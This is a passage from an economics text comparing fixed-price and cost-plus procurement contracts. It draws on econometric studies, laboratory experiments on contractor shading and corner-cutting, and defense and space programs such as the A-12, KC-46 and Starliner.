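### Why raw overruns mislead

If buyers give cost-plus contracts to harder projects, those projects will tend to have larger overruns even if the type of contract has no effect on overruns. Economists call this a selection problem.

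| Contract | Overrun on simple projects | Overrun on complex projects | Average overrun in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 2% (90 projects) | 25% (10 projects) | 4.3% |
| Cost-plus | 5% (10 projects) | 20% (90 projects) | 18.5% |

The average overrun in the records is more than four times as large under cost-plus. But if the buyer had used a fixed price for all 200 projects, the average overrun would have been 13.5%, compared with 12.5% under cost-plus for all of them. A rule requiring fixed prices would slightly increase overruns in this example, even though the records seem to support it.

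Researchers can try to compare only projects of similar complexity, but they rarely observe everything the buyer knew. A buyer may have noticed that the soil looked unstable or that its own managers disagreed about what they wanted. Selection can also make cost-plus contracts look better than they are, since more reliable contractors tend to receive them.

A more convincing approach is to find something that affects the contract but is unrelated to the project's difficulty, such as the retirement of government staff.

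### When contracting officers are short of time

*Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms* studied 150,000 US government contracts from 85 procurement offices over 11 years. When contracting officers retire, their colleagues take on more work. If the timing of retirements is unrelated to what the office is buying, comparing busy periods with quieter ones shows how time pressure affects the contracts.

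Overworked offices used fewer firm-fixed-price contracts and relied less on competition. Their contracts also cost more and were more likely to be renegotiated. This is good evidence for Bajari and Tadelis's claim that planning and fixed prices reinforce each other. An officer with less time cannot write plans that are as complete, and incomplete plans make a fixed price riskier. In their model, extra workload has the same effect as greater complexity, because it makes each additional instruction harder to write.

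The study does not show that the change in contract type caused the higher costs. An overworked officer may also negotiate less carefully, invite fewer bidders or overlook waste during the work, and any of these could raise costs even if the contract type stayed the same. A rule requiring fixed prices would not give the office's staff more time to plan.

The number of staff can also affect what the buyer receives. Giuffrida and Raiteri (2022), in *Buyers' Workload and R&D Procurement Outcomes*, used unexpected retirements to study research contracts at the US Air Force Research Lab. With the budget and the number of purchases unchanged, an additional officer raised the probability that a contract led to patents by 2.5 percentage points. Patents are only a rough measure of useful research, but the result suggests that saving money on administration can lead to worse research, and cost-reimbursement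 contracts need more administration than fixed-price ones.

### What changes cost on highway contracts

Buyers may avoid fixed prices on complex projects because changes are expensive, but their choices do not show how expensive. Bajari and colleagues measured the cost of these changes in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, a study of highway paving. They used the fact that experienced contractors expect some changes and account for them in their bids.

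A contractor will bid lower to win the job if it expects a change to bring profitable extra work, and higher if it expects the change to bring costly delays and arguments. Bajari and colleagues found that bidders responded to the gaps in the contracts and that adaptation costs were an important influence on their bids. They then built a structural model to infer from the bids the costs and profits that would make those bids sensible.

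They estimate that adaptation costs account for 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, or $75,000 to $140,000 on a $1 million paving contract. These costs cover disruption and disputes, on top of the cost of the extra work itself. The buyer pays for them through higher bids, so they would not appear in the records as an overrun.

By comparison, the contractors' markups from private information and market power were much smaller. These markups include the information rent that the contracts in Laffont and Tirole's theory are designed to limit. For this kind of work, the theory of costly changes therefore seems to address the larger problem. Several firms can usually pave a road, and competition among them keeps markups low, so the comparison may not hold for a fighter jet that only one or two firms can build.

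Most US highway contracts set a fixed rate for each unit of work, such as a ton of asphalt, and adjust the total when the final quantities differ from the estimates. The contractor bears the risk that a ton will cost more than expected, and the buyer bears the risk that the job will need more tons. Adaptation costs can therefore be substantial even when some adjustments are automatic.

The estimates do not show which type of contract is cheaper, because cost-plus would avoid only part of these costs. In the earlier example of Bajari and Tadelis's model, a fixed price lowered the cost of a job from 110 to 100. If cost-plus avoided the whole expected loss of 7.5 to 14, it would cancel most or all of that saving. If it avoided only half the loss, the fixed price would still be cheaper.

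### More bidders, worse performance

The usual advice to public buyers is to attract as many bidders as possible. A well-known result in auction theory, by Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer, holds that one extra serious bidder is worth more than any amount of bargaining power. Bajari and colleagues accept this when the buyer knows exactly what it is buying, but doubt that it applies to projects that will need changes after signing.

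In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) tested how extra competition affects US defense contracts. A regulation requires agencies to publicize contract opportunities on one side of a cutoff but not the other. Contracts close to the cutoff should otherwise be similar, so a sudden difference in their results probably comes from the publicity.

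Advertising contracts brought in more bidders and lowered award prices, but it also led to larger cost overruns and longer delays. Suppose an agency could hire a familiar firm for 100, and the firm would run 3 over budget. If the agency advertises the job, an unfamiliar firm might win with a bid of 94 and then run 12 over. The award price would be 6 lower, but the agency would pay 106 instead of 103.

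The lower price may or may not make up for the worse performance. Carril and colleagues estimated a model in which the buyer decides how much competition to seek. They found large differences in how well contractors performed, and concluded that simple adjustments to the regulation could save the government significant money. When contractors differ this much, a buyer that chooses by price alone may lose more from hiring a poor performer than it gains from a lower bid.

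The results fit the theory of incomplete contracts better than a theory in which the buyer's only problem is the contractor's hidden costs. If hidden costs were the only problem, more competition would lower the price and the contractor's rent, but there would be no reason for it to make delays worse. The study is about how buyers choose contractors, though, and does not compare fixed-price with cost-reimbursement contracts.

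### The price of certainty

Even an accurately measured overrun can be misleading, because it depends on the starting price. Suppose a contractor agrees to a fixed price of 120, which includes a large allowance for risk, and changes raise the final payment to 122. Under cost-plus, the same project might have had an estimated cost of 100 and a final cost, including the fee, of 113. The overrun is less than 2% under the fixed price and 13% under cost-plus, but the buyer would have paid 9 less under cost-plus.

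In the 1960s, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara took the smaller overruns on incentive contracts as a sign that they were more efficient than cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. The overruns may also have been smaller because a contractor that has to pay part of any overrun has more reason to negotiate a generous target, as may have happened with Bethlehem's ships in the First World War.

In *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, Makovšek and Bridge argue that public buyers pay too much attention to overruns. Overruns are easy to measure and can damage reputations, but it is much harder to tell whether a project was expensive to begin with. This focus on overruns makes contracts that promise a set cost and completion date look better than they are.

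They suggest that the risk premium in high-powered contracts for major projects builds up along the supply chain. For example, a job might cost 100 under cost-plus. Under a fixed price, everyone works more efficiently and the cost falls to 90, half of which goes to subcontractors. The subcontractors add 10% to their prices to cover their risks, and the main contractor then adds 10% to the whole, including the subcontractors' allowance. The fixed price comes to about 104, so the buyer pays more even though the work costs less.

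This agrees with the theory of risk-averse contractors and does not depend on adaptation costs. A risk premium may be worth paying, since the buyer avoids the risk of an overrun. A small town that could not pay for a large overrun might reasonably accept a higher price. A national government with hundreds of projects has less reason to, because savings on some projects partly offset overruns on others.

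Makovšek and Bridge also found that some of the theory's other predictions fit the evidence poorly, especially for large and complex projects. In theory, negotiating with contractors or hiring one firm for both design and construction should reduce later renegotiation, but neither clearly does. They think an important reason is that public buyers cannot specify all their needs in advance. This weakens the case for moving public projects from auctions to negotiation. A private buyer that knows what it wants may gain more from negotiating before signing than a government agency whose requirements are still changing.

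Most of the available evidence comes from road contracts in wealthy countries. Makovšek and Bridge also count contracts with fixed unit rates as cost-plus, although the contractor bears the cost of each unit. Much of the comparison is therefore between a fixed total price and fixed unit rates, so it is weaker evidence about contracts that reimburse everything a contractor spends.

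## Evidence from laboratory experiments

Researchers using contract records can't fully separate the effect of a contract from the difficulty of the work it covers. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what each job costs and can test different contracts on the same jobs. Participants, usually students, play buyers and contractors at computer terminals and receive their profits in cash. The experimenter can also observe things an auditor can't, such as how hard a contractor tried to cut costs.

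### Cost sharing in auctions

Cox, Isaac and colleagues (1996), in *Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection in Procurement Contracting*, compared fixed-price and cost-sharing contracts in a market with both of the buyer's information problems. Bidders with private information about their costs competed in sealed-bid auctions. The lowest bidder received its own bid in some auctions and the second-lowest bid in others. The winner could then make an unmonitored effort to reduce its costs, which also depended on chance.

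Cost sharing reduced what the buyer spent, but it was inefficient because contractors wasted money and had cost overruns. The buyer can spend less despite the waste if the contractor's rent falls by more than the amount wasted, as in the earlier example with two types of contractor. The experiment therefore supports Laffont and Tirole's tradeoff.

In *Contracting inside an organization*, Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2006) found a clearer advantage for cost sharing. Their experiment imitated how NASA buys a series of space science missions. Three of the six researchers worked at NASA. Cost sharing produced significantly more value per dollar than NASA's existing system of cost caps. It directed money to better projects and gave contractors more reason to find cheaper methods.

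The two results are compatible because they compare sharing with different contracts. Cost sharing weakens the incentive that a fixed price gives. A cap limits spending but does not in itself reward a contractor for finishing well below it, so adding a share of the savings can strengthen the incentive.

Full-strength incentives can also work almost as well as theory predicts. In *Auctioning Incentive Contracts: An Experimental Study* (Onderstal and Van de Meerendonk, 2009), 60 students competed for projects that paid the winner 10 points for each extra unit of output, exactly what the unit was worth to the buyer. The more efficient of two bidders won only about three-quarters of the time. Buyer and suppliers together still achieved about 97% of the predicted gain, presumably because the less efficient bidder won mostly when the two were similarly efficient. The students had practice rounds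 and a profit calculator, and the buyer could measure everything it cared about.

### Low bids and poor work

Akai, Saijo and Serizawa (2009), in *Auctions for Public Construction with Corner-cutting*, studied fixed-price contracts whose winners could save money by building badly. Quality was the share of the proper cost that the winner spent. The chance of detection equaled the share left unspent, and the penalty was twice the unspent amount. But a bankrupt firm could pay only what it had, and two of the four firms in each auction started with no cash.

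Suppose a building costs 30 to construct properly and the price is 20. A firm with plenty of cash expects to lose money at this price, however much it skimps. A firm with no cash maximizes its expected profit by spending 10 on construction. It then has a one-in-three chance of escaping detection and keeping the other 10, and otherwise it goes bankrupt with no money of its own to lose. Its expected profit is 3.3, so it can underbid the firm with plenty of cash.

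In theory, the firms without cash bid the price down to zero and build nothing. In the experiment, firms without cash won, and both the winning bids and the quality were very low. Akai and colleagues see this as a reason for minimum prices and for restricting who may bid, even though such rules limit competition. The design was an extreme case because it guaranteed that at least two bidders had nothing to lose. Still, the result shows how a penalty for poor work can fail when the buyer does not check whether bidders could pay it.

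### Contracts as reference points

In these experiments, contractors skimp because it is profitable. Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008 that contractors may also do worse work out of resentment. In their theory, the parties to a contract agreed in a competitive market don't feel entitled to anything outside it. But if the contract allows several outcomes, each side may feel entitled to one that favors it. A party that gets less than it feels entitled to is aggrieved and "shades", meaning it does the minimum instead of cooperating fully.

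A flexible price can adjust when costs rise, but it tends to cause resentment, which a rigid price largely avoids. This drawback arises even when both sides know the costs, unlike the weak cost control in Bajari and Tadelis's model.

*Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) tested this idea with students in Zurich. Two sellers competed for each buyer's contract. The product cost the seller either 20 (with 80% probability) or 80 (with 20% probability) to make, and both sides learned the cost after signing. Normal quality was worth 140 to the buyer. The seller could instead deliver low quality, worth 100 to the buyer, but this cost the seller an extra 5, so neither side could profit from shading. If they did not trade, each side received 10.

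The buyer chose between two kinds of contract. Under a rigid contract, an auction set a single price, which was always too low to cover the high cost, so the two sides traded only when the cost was low. Under a flexible contract, the auction set a minimum price, and the buyer picked the final price after learning the cost. That price had to cover the seller's cost and could not exceed 140. The flexible contract was not cost-plus, because the buyer had discretion over the price.

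If everyone cared only about money, sellers would never shade and buyers would pay the lowest price allowed. The buyer could then expect a profit of 93 from a flexible contract and 86 from a rigid one. The students behaved differently:

| Average result | Rigid price, low cost | Flexible price, low cost | Flexible price, high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40.7 | 51.1 | 98.4 |
| Deliveries of low quality | 6% | 25% | 30% |
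| Buyer's profit | 96.8 | 78.9 | 29.7 |
| Seller's profit | 20.4 | 29.8 | 16.9 |

When the cost was low, buyers with flexible contracts usually paid more than the minimum, but a quarter of the sellers still shaded, and more than 40% did at the lowest prices. These buyers would have had to pay at least 75 to get the quality that buyers with rigid contracts got for about 41.

Including rounds without trade, buyers earned an average of 77.9 under rigid contracts and 68.9 under flexible ones. Sellers earned 18.1 and 27.2 respectively, so the combined gain was about 96 under both. Without shading, the combined gain would have been 100 under rigid contracts and 108 under flexible ones. Shading therefore offset the entire gain from being able to trade when costs were high.

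The comparison depends on the numbers the experimenters chose, as Fehr and colleagues acknowledge. If people kept behaving as they do in the table, the buyer would be better off with a flexible contract once the chance of a high cost passed about 48%. The buyer's and seller's combined gains would be larger with a flexible contract once that chance passed about 24%.

### Did the contract cause the shading?

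Buyers chose the contracts themselves, so this experiment does not remove every kind of selection. A random device set the costs, so buyers couldn't reserve one contract for harder jobs. But spiteful sellers might have preferred flexible contracts. This is unlikely to explain the results, because every seller delivered under both kinds of contract at least once. Of the 68 sellers, 27 never shaded and 24 shaded only under flexible contracts. The other 17 shaded at least once under a rigid contract.

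Fehr and colleagues let buyers choose the contracts, instead of assigning them, also because a seller may react differently to a buyer who gives up control of the price than to an experimenter who takes it away. Charness and Ellman examine this question in *Choosing and Not Choosing with and without Communication* and point out that different sorts of buyers may choose different contracts.

A simple dislike of unequal profits cannot explain the results, because sellers earned less under rigid contracts when the cost was low, yet shaded less. Whether the other party could have been more generous seems to matter. In an earlier bargaining experiment that Fehr and colleagues discuss, one person proposed how to divide ten points, and the other could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. About 44% of people rejected an offer of two points when the proposer could have offered five. Fewer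 rejected it when the proposer had no choice.

### When a low price seems fair

In a further test, Fehr and colleagues lowered the maximum flexible price from 140 to 95, the least a buyer could pay when the cost was high. Buyers then had no discretion over the price when the cost was high, and low-quality deliveries fell from 30% to 5%, even though sellers received slightly less. When the cost was low, low-quality deliveries fell from 25% to 19%, again at a lower average price.

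A flexible contract therefore does less damage when it leaves less to argue about. By the same logic, a clause that ties the price of a change to its recorded cost should cause less resentment than one that lets the buyer decide the price. The building contracts that Chakravarty and MacLeod studied contain such clauses, but the experiment did not test them.

Competition also helped sellers accept a low price. When a random device set the terms instead of an auction, using prices from the earlier auctions, low-quality deliveries under rigid contracts rose from 6% to 16%. In Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* (2009), buyers already knew the price when they chose a rigid contract, and 33% of deliveries under those contracts were low quality. Sellers seem to have blamed buyers more for knowingly imposing a low price than for accepting whatever price the device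 produced.

This limits how far the results apply to complex projects, because buyers often negotiate contracts for them with a single firm. A fixed price that a powerful buyer imposes in private talks may cause the resentment that a competitive auction avoids.

Real buyers and sellers also make informal agreements and renegotiate. Another experiment by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, allowed both and still found the central effect.

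### Renegotiating with and without a contract

An earlier contract determines what each side gets if a renegotiation fails, and it may also change what each side considers reasonable. Bartling and Schmidt (2015) isolated the second effect in *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations*. Some pairs of buyers and sellers renegotiated a contract, while others bargained without an earlier contract but faced the same payoffs if they failed to agree.

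Sellers asked for markups 45% lower when there was an earlier contract, so a seller who would otherwise have asked for 20 above cost would ask for 11. This restraint should reduce hold-up. Theories in which only the money at stake matters may therefore overstate how much contractors demand for changes.

But an earlier contract also made buyers more likely to reject a given markup. A markup that seems acceptable in a new negotiation can look like a breach of faith once the parties have agreed on a price. Whether more of the worthwhile changes go ahead depends on which reaction is stronger. Unlike the effects on shading, these effects were no stronger when the original contract had come from competition.

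### From students to large projects

Acting on resentment costs little when payments are small. Participants in the Zurich experiments earned an average of 59 Swiss francs for about two hours. Shading cost a seller a third of a franc and the buyer about 2.70 francs. A shipyard is less likely to give up millions to punish a customer, especially if its managers answer to shareholders.

The experiment made shading expensive so that greed could not explain it, but on real projects careless work usually saves the contractor money. A resentful contractor then has two reasons to skimp, so grievance might matter even if few firms would pay to act on it. The engineers and site managers who do the work could also act on a grievance, whatever the owners want.

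Participants' inexperience casts more doubt on some results than on others. In Onderstal and Van de Meerendonk's experiment, buyers initially did better when suppliers bid on output as well as price, but the difference disappeared as the students learned. The low bids that caused overruns in the experiment by Cox and colleagues might also be rarer among professional estimators. But the gap in shading between rigid and flexible contracts remained stable over all 15 rounds in Zurich, so inexperience probably doesn't explain it.

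The experiment in Zurich also left out much of what happens on a large project. Sellers were anonymous and met new buyers at random, so they could not build a reputation or hope for repeat business, either of which might have restrained them. Both sides saw the true cost, whereas on a building site they may disagree about whether bad plans or bad workmanship caused an overrun. Fehr and colleagues suggest that even slight differences in information could let each side convince itself that the facts are in its favor, which would create more grievance. Only the price could change, so no one had to tear out finished work or reschedule subcontractors. The experiment therefore does not measure how much a flexible contract saves when the design has to change.

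## Evidence from aircraft and spacecraft programs

When an air force or a space agency orders something nobody has built before, the design will almost certainly change after signing. Bajari and Tadelis's theory predicts that fixed prices will work badly on such projects, but US agencies have used them anyway. *Fixed-Price Development Contracts* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Lu, 2012) describes how the Defense Department turned to fixed prices in the 1960s, after cost-plus programs had run far over budget, and has periodically returned to them since.

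### Bidding low to win the program

The firm that develops an aircraft is usually the only one that can build it, so the winner of a development contract can hope for years of production orders without competition. This gives bidders a reason to bid below their expected cost, a practice known as buying in. Suppose development costs 100 and gives the winner an 80% chance of production orders with a profit of 40. The expected profit from production is 32, so a firm can bid as little as 68 for the development work, beat a rival that bids its full cost of 100, and still expect to break even.

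The buyer may welcome the low price, but it may also approve a program at 68 that it would have rejected at 100. The contractor then has to recover the difference. It can charge more for production or changes, or it can ask for a better contract if the buyer can't let it fail.

In 2018 Boeing won a fixed-price contract to develop the MQ-25, an unmanned tanker for the US Navy. In its annual report for 2025, Boeing (2026) states that it recorded a loss of $291 million "in connection with winning the competition". Companies record the whole expected loss on such a contract as soon as they foresee it, so Boeing expected from the outset to lose money on the development work. It presumably hoped to earn the money back on later orders. In 2024 the Navy added $657 million for two more test aircraft and other work on a cost-reimbursement basis. Boeing still raised its expected loss by $339 million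 that year.

The 1965 contract for the C-5, a very large Air Force transport aircraft, had a price formula that let the contractor recover cost overruns on the first order through a higher price on the second. Lockheed won with a bid of $1.9 billion, against $2 billion from Douglas and $2.2 billion from Boeing. The Air Force's evaluators had preferred Boeing's design, but senior officials overruled them because Lockheed was cheaper. The contract covered development and 115 aircraft, in two orders. The price ceiling was 130% of the target cost. If the first order's cost exceeded that ceiling, the target cost of the second would rise by 1.5% for each percentage point of excess. Once the first order passed 140.5% of its target, the increase would become 2% for each point.

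The table shows how this formula could reward waste, assuming that each order starts with a target cost of 1,000 and that the second order costs 1,400 to build. Both orders have a target profit of 10%, and the Air Force pays 70% of any overrun up to the ceiling.

| Cost of first order | Profit on first order | Target cost of second order | Profit on second order | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
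| 1,300 | 0 | 1,000 | −100 | −100 |
| 1,400 | −100 | 1,150 | 40 | −60 |
| 1,410 | −110 | 1,220 | 68 | −42 |

Spending an extra 110 on the first order reduces the contractor's total loss by 58. Lockheed may not have overspent on purpose, though, because technical trouble alone could explain the overrun. In tests, for example, the wings cracked at 128% of the load limit, short of the required 150%. By 1968 Lockheed's estimate for development and the first order had risen from $1.28 billion to $2.34 billion.

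The formula did not rescue Lockheed, because the Air Force cut the second order from 57 aircraft to 23. In 1971, with Lockheed close to bankruptcy, the Air Force replaced the contract with one that repaid the company's costs minus a fixed loss of $200 million. The government also backed a $250 million loan. Taxpayers therefore paid much of an overrun that the original contract had assigned to Lockheed.

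The fixed price also hindered sensible changes. In 1968 Lockheed asked the Air Force to relax the weight limit, and then offered more engine thrust in exchange. The Air Force refused both times, so Lockheed had to save weight with uncommon materials, and costs rose sharply. Lockheed also spent heavily on features that many people considered unnecessary, such as the ability to land on rough runways, which the aircraft never achieved. According to Gansler and colleagues, both sides would have gained from dropping some of these features early. Bajari and Tadelis's theory predicts this kind of failed bargain.

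### The A-12 and the limits of a ceiling

In January 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers. The fixed-price incentive contract set a target cost of $3.98 billion, a target profit of $398 million and a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The contractors bore 40% of any overrun until costs reached about $4.66 billion. Above that point the price ceiling applied, and they bore every additional dollar.

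The aircraft was hard to design for both stealth and carrier use, because hard landings, ocean spray and sun damaged the finish that helped it evade radar. The contractors also had little experience building large structures from composite materials, and had to develop the technology while designing the aircraft. The aircraft ended up 10% to 30% heavier than the specification allowed.

In April 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12 program would stay within its original cost estimate. Five weeks later, on June 1, the contractors told the Navy that they could not absorb the coming overrun. *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991), a report by Congress's spending auditor, GAO, traces how the estimates diverged. By the time the program was cancelled, the contractors expected the work to cost about $5.4 billion, while the Navy expected $7.5 billion. At the Navy's figure,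 the contractors would have lost $2.7 billion.

The method of payment may have delayed news of the program's problems. Each month the Navy reimbursed 80% of the contractors' costs, and it paid the rest when they reached a milestone such as a design review. According to *How the A-12 Went Down* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, pressure to keep this cash coming in gave managers a reason to be optimistic about progress. A contractor on a fixed price may therefore report its costs poorly even if it controls them carefully.

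At the end of 1990, the contractors claimed another $1.4 billion. According to GAO, they argued that the Navy had withheld vital information and disrupted their work, and that the contract was commercially impossible to perform. Cheney had the program canceled a week later. The Navy had spent almost $2.7 billion and received no aircraft. Half of that money had paid for six design and management reviews, and the data from these and other reports filled about 125 file drawers.

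The Navy demanded the other $1.35 billion back but agreed to wait, partly because repayment might have weakened the contractors enough to endanger other defense programs. The dispute lasted until 2014. AIN's *20-Year Legal Battle Over Canceled A-12 Ends* (2014) describes the settlement, in which General Dynamics and Boeing, which had acquired McDonnell Douglas, each agreed to provide $200 million in goods and services. The Navy's net cost was still about $2.3 billion, before inflation and legal costs. The ceiling would have protected the Navy fully only if the contractors had finished the job. As in the experiment with bankrupt builders, a loss disciplines a contractor only up to the amount it can pay or the buyer is willing to make it pay.

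### Boeing's KC-46 tanker

The KC-46, a tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight, should have suited a fixed price better than the A-12. Boeing adapted it from its 767 airliner, so the design was less novel, and the company was large enough to survive heavy losses. In 2011 the Air Force gave Boeing a fixed-price incentive contract to develop the tanker and deliver the first four. Boeing had to pay all costs above a ceiling of $4.9 billion. The contract also included priced options for 13 production lots, 179 aircraft in all.

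Under these options, Boeing could not make up for a low bid in the usual way, by raising its prices once the Air Force depended on the aircraft. Any mistake in the original estimate would also recur with every tanker. If Boeing had underestimated the cost of each by $10 million, it would have lost about $1.8 billion over 179 aircraft.

Boeing was still adding to its losses 14 years after signing the KC-46 contract. It raised its expected loss by $2.0 billion in 2024 and by $714 million in 2025, mainly because it expected to spend more on manufacturing and engineering support for production. The 2025 figure includes a $565 million charge that Boeing announced in January 2026. Estimates of the total loss all exceed the whole development price. Breaking Defense (2026) put the total at more than $7 billion, Defense One's *Boeing takes $565m hit on KC-46 tanker* (2026) at roughly $8 billion, and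 Everstine's *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge* at $9.55 billion.

The Air Force received its tankers late and with defects. Boeing was due to supply 18 tankers by August 2017 but did not deliver the first until January 2019. Among the aircraft's most serious problems has been the remote vision system, the cameras and screen that the operator relies on to guide the refueling boom. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker* (2022) linked the system to two critical deficiencies, faults that could cause death, injury, or the loss of or damage to an aircraft. The Air Force does not expect to start installing a new vision system until 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Plan Vows Readiness Boost but Vision System Slips to 2028*.

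By the spring of 2026, Boeing had delivered 105 KC-46 tankers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that only 62% of the KC-46 fleet was fit for its missions in fiscal 2024, compared with just under 68% of the KC-135s, the Eisenhower-era tankers it is meant to replace. Officials at KC-46 units told GAO they were concerned about Boeing's quality control, according to Aviation Week's *Watchdog Report Details KC-135, KC-46 Readiness Issues*. The fixed price may have encouraged skimping, but Boeing has had quality problems on its airliners too.

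In November 2026 the Air Force ordered the last 15 tankers under the 2011 contract for $2.82 billion, according to Scanlon (2026), in *US Air Force buys final KC-46 lot under Boeing's original tanker deal*. It also plans to buy up to 75 more at new prices. The Aviationist's *Boeing Records $565 Million Loss on KC-46 Tanker Program* (2026) reports that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, called the original deal "a bad contract for the last decade" and said that the company wants to make money on the next one. But the Air Force will not commit money for the new aircraft until Boeing has a definite plan for fixing five critical deficiencies, according to Defense Daily's *Mitigation Or Fix Of Five Cat 1 KC-46A Deficiencies Needed*.

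### Boeing's other fixed-price programs

Boeing also lost money on fixed-price defense programs other than the tanker. Charges on its five major ones came to $1.6 billion in 2023 (Losey, 2024, *Boeing defense unit reports $139M loss across three major programs*), and were much higher in 2024. The table shows how much Boeing added to its expected losses on five programs, in millions of dollars.

| Program | Added in 2024 | Added in 2025 |
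|---|---|---|
| KC-46A tanker | 2,002 | 714 |
| T-7A training jet | 1,770 | Immaterial |
| Starliner spacecraft | 523 | Immaterial |
| VC-25B presidential aircraft | 379 | 60 |
| MQ-25 unmanned tanker | 339 | Immaterial |

The 2024 figures total $5.0 billion. The T-7A loss was about twice the jet's original development price of $860 million. It came mostly from higher supplier costs for aircraft that Boeing had not yet built, so here too, agreeing on a price early exposed the company to losses in production.

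The VC-25B, the next Air Force One, also began with an existing aircraft. Boeing agreed to convert two 747 airliners under a firm-fixed-price contract now worth about $4 billion, but had to redesign wiring and parts of the structure. In July 2026 it announced another $280 million loss, which brought its total losses on the program to about $2.8 billion, and the program was about four years late (Walsh, 2026, *Boeing's Air Force One Program Faces Another $280 Million Loss*).

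The five losing programs are weaker evidence against fixed-price development than five independent tests would be, because Boeing made all the bids. The company may simply have been bad at estimating costs or managing engineering projects in these years. Higher supplier costs also contributed to the losses on at least two of the programs.

### Two spacecraft under the same type of contract

NASA's commercial crew program comes closer to a controlled comparison. In 2014 the agency awarded Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to develop spacecraft and fly astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's was worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX's up to $2.6 billion.

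SpaceX flew its first astronauts in May 2020 and had launched eight regular crews by June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner first carried people. NASA brought Starliner back empty after problems with its propulsion system, and the two astronauts returned later on a SpaceX craft. Boeing's losses on the program have passed $2 billion. At the start of 2026, Boeing was still working toward NASA's certification to carry crews.

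Boeing and SpaceX both had a fixed price, so the type of contract cannot explain the difference between them. One likely reason is that SpaceX had been flying cargo to the station since 2012 in an earlier version of its capsule. In Bajari and Tadelis's terms, SpaceX probably had more complete plans when it signed, and the job was less complex for it than for Boeing. The price NASA paid does not show whether SpaceX made a profit.

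NASA also agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above its fixed prices, according to *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General. NASA did so partly to avoid a gap in flights and partly to keep Boeing in the program. The Inspector General estimated that a seat would cost $90 million on Boeing's Starliner and $55 million on SpaceX's Crew Dragon.

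### A cost-plus overrun and a cost-plus success

Boeing has also run far over budget under cost-plus contracts. It builds the core stage of the Space Launch System, NASA's rocket for sending astronauts back to the Moon, and its fee depends partly on how NASA rates its performance. In *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Stages Contract* (2018), the Inspector General projected that Boeing would spend at least $8.9 billion through 2021, twice the amount planned. Delivery of the first core stage had slipped by two and a half years. NASA had still paid Boeing $323 million in award and incentive fees, 90% of those available.

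In 2023 the Inspector General found about another $6 billion in cost increases on the contracts for the rocket's boosters and engines. The rocket first flew in November 2022, almost six years after the date Congress originally set.

These results fit the theory of moral hazard, but the contract was not the only possible cause. Congress had told NASA to build on existing Space Shuttle contracts and hardware where practicable, which limited competition and restricted the design. Boeing built both Starliner and the core stage in the same decade, and both were late and expensive. The clearest difference is that Boeing paid for most of the overrun on Starliner, while NASA paid for the overrun on the core stage and also paid Boeing a fee.

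Cost-plus development can also go well. The Air Force developed the F-117, the first operational aircraft designed around stealth, under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract from 1978. In 1993 dollars, development cost about $2.5 billion, against an estimate of $3.0 billion. The Air Force set only three minimum requirements, for the mission profile, the weapons load, and takeoff and landing distances. It treated the other specifications as goals, so the engineers could make tradeoffs without renegotiating the contract.

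The Air Force then gave Lockheed stronger incentives to control costs as the design matured, buying the first 28 production aircraft under fixed-price incentive contracts and the last 31 at firm fixed prices. The theory of costly changes supports this sequence. But the program also had other advantages. Lockheed had already flown two test aircraft before the main contract, the requirements hardly changed, and secrecy kept the number of officials involved small.

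### Who paid and what the work cost

A fixed price can save the buyer money without making the work any cheaper. By the end of 2025, the KC-46 development contract and the first 12 production lots were worth about $32 billion. If Boeing lost $8 billion on top of that, the work cost about $40 billion, and Boeing's shareholders paid a fifth of it. (The sum is rough, since Boeing's losses include forecasts for aircraft it has not yet built.)

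Nobody knows what the tankers would have cost under a cost-plus contract. If the work would have cost $36 billion, excluding any fee, because the Air Force could have dropped troublesome requirements and avoided disputes, then the fixed price saved the Air Force $4 billion but raised the total cost by $4 billion. If Boeing would instead have been less careful under cost-plus and spent $44 billion, again excluding any fee, then the fixed price saved the Air Force $12 billion and reduced the total cost by $4 billion. Boeing's loss would be $8 billion in both cases, so we cannot judge from it whether the contract was efficient.

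The contract price also leaves out the cost of waiting. Because the KC-46 is late and often unavailable, the Air Force has to fly the KC-135s more and spend more on maintenance. Boeing may also recover some of its loss by charging the government more for the next 75 tankers. The Air Force already has crews, spare parts and training for the KC-46, so switching to another supplier would be expensive.

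### The case for fixed prices

The tanker contract still gave the Air Force much of what it wanted. GAO acknowledged that the ceiling had limited the government's financial risk. The Air Force received more than 100 aircraft at prices it had negotiated in 2011, while Boeing covered billions of dollars in overruns. Under the kind of contract NASA used for the Space Launch System, taxpayers would have covered those overruns.

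Defenders of fixed prices can also argue that famous failures give a distorted picture. A company has to announce a loss on a fixed-price contract to its investors, whereas an overrun under cost-plus may appear as several years of larger budget requests. Gansler and colleagues chose three aircraft, the C-5, A-12 and F-111, to highlight the risks of fixed prices, and the F-117 to illustrate good results under cost-plus. Such selected cases can show how a contract fails but not how often, and the effect of the contract can't be separated from the difficulty of the work in a single program.

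A ceiling may also force a decision that a cost-plus contract lets everyone postpone. The A-12 contractors had to admit that they could not absorb the overrun, and the Navy stopped after spending $2.7 billion of the $7.5 billion it expected development to cost. Under a cost-plus contract, the Navy might have kept paying. However, the contractors also had a reason to hide the trouble for as long as they could, which weakens this argument.

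Large losses may lead contractors to bid more realistically later. Boeing has said it wants to understand the full cost of a tanker before pricing the next order. If contractors stop bidding below their expected costs, agencies will see higher prices from the start and can turn down programs that are not worth the money.

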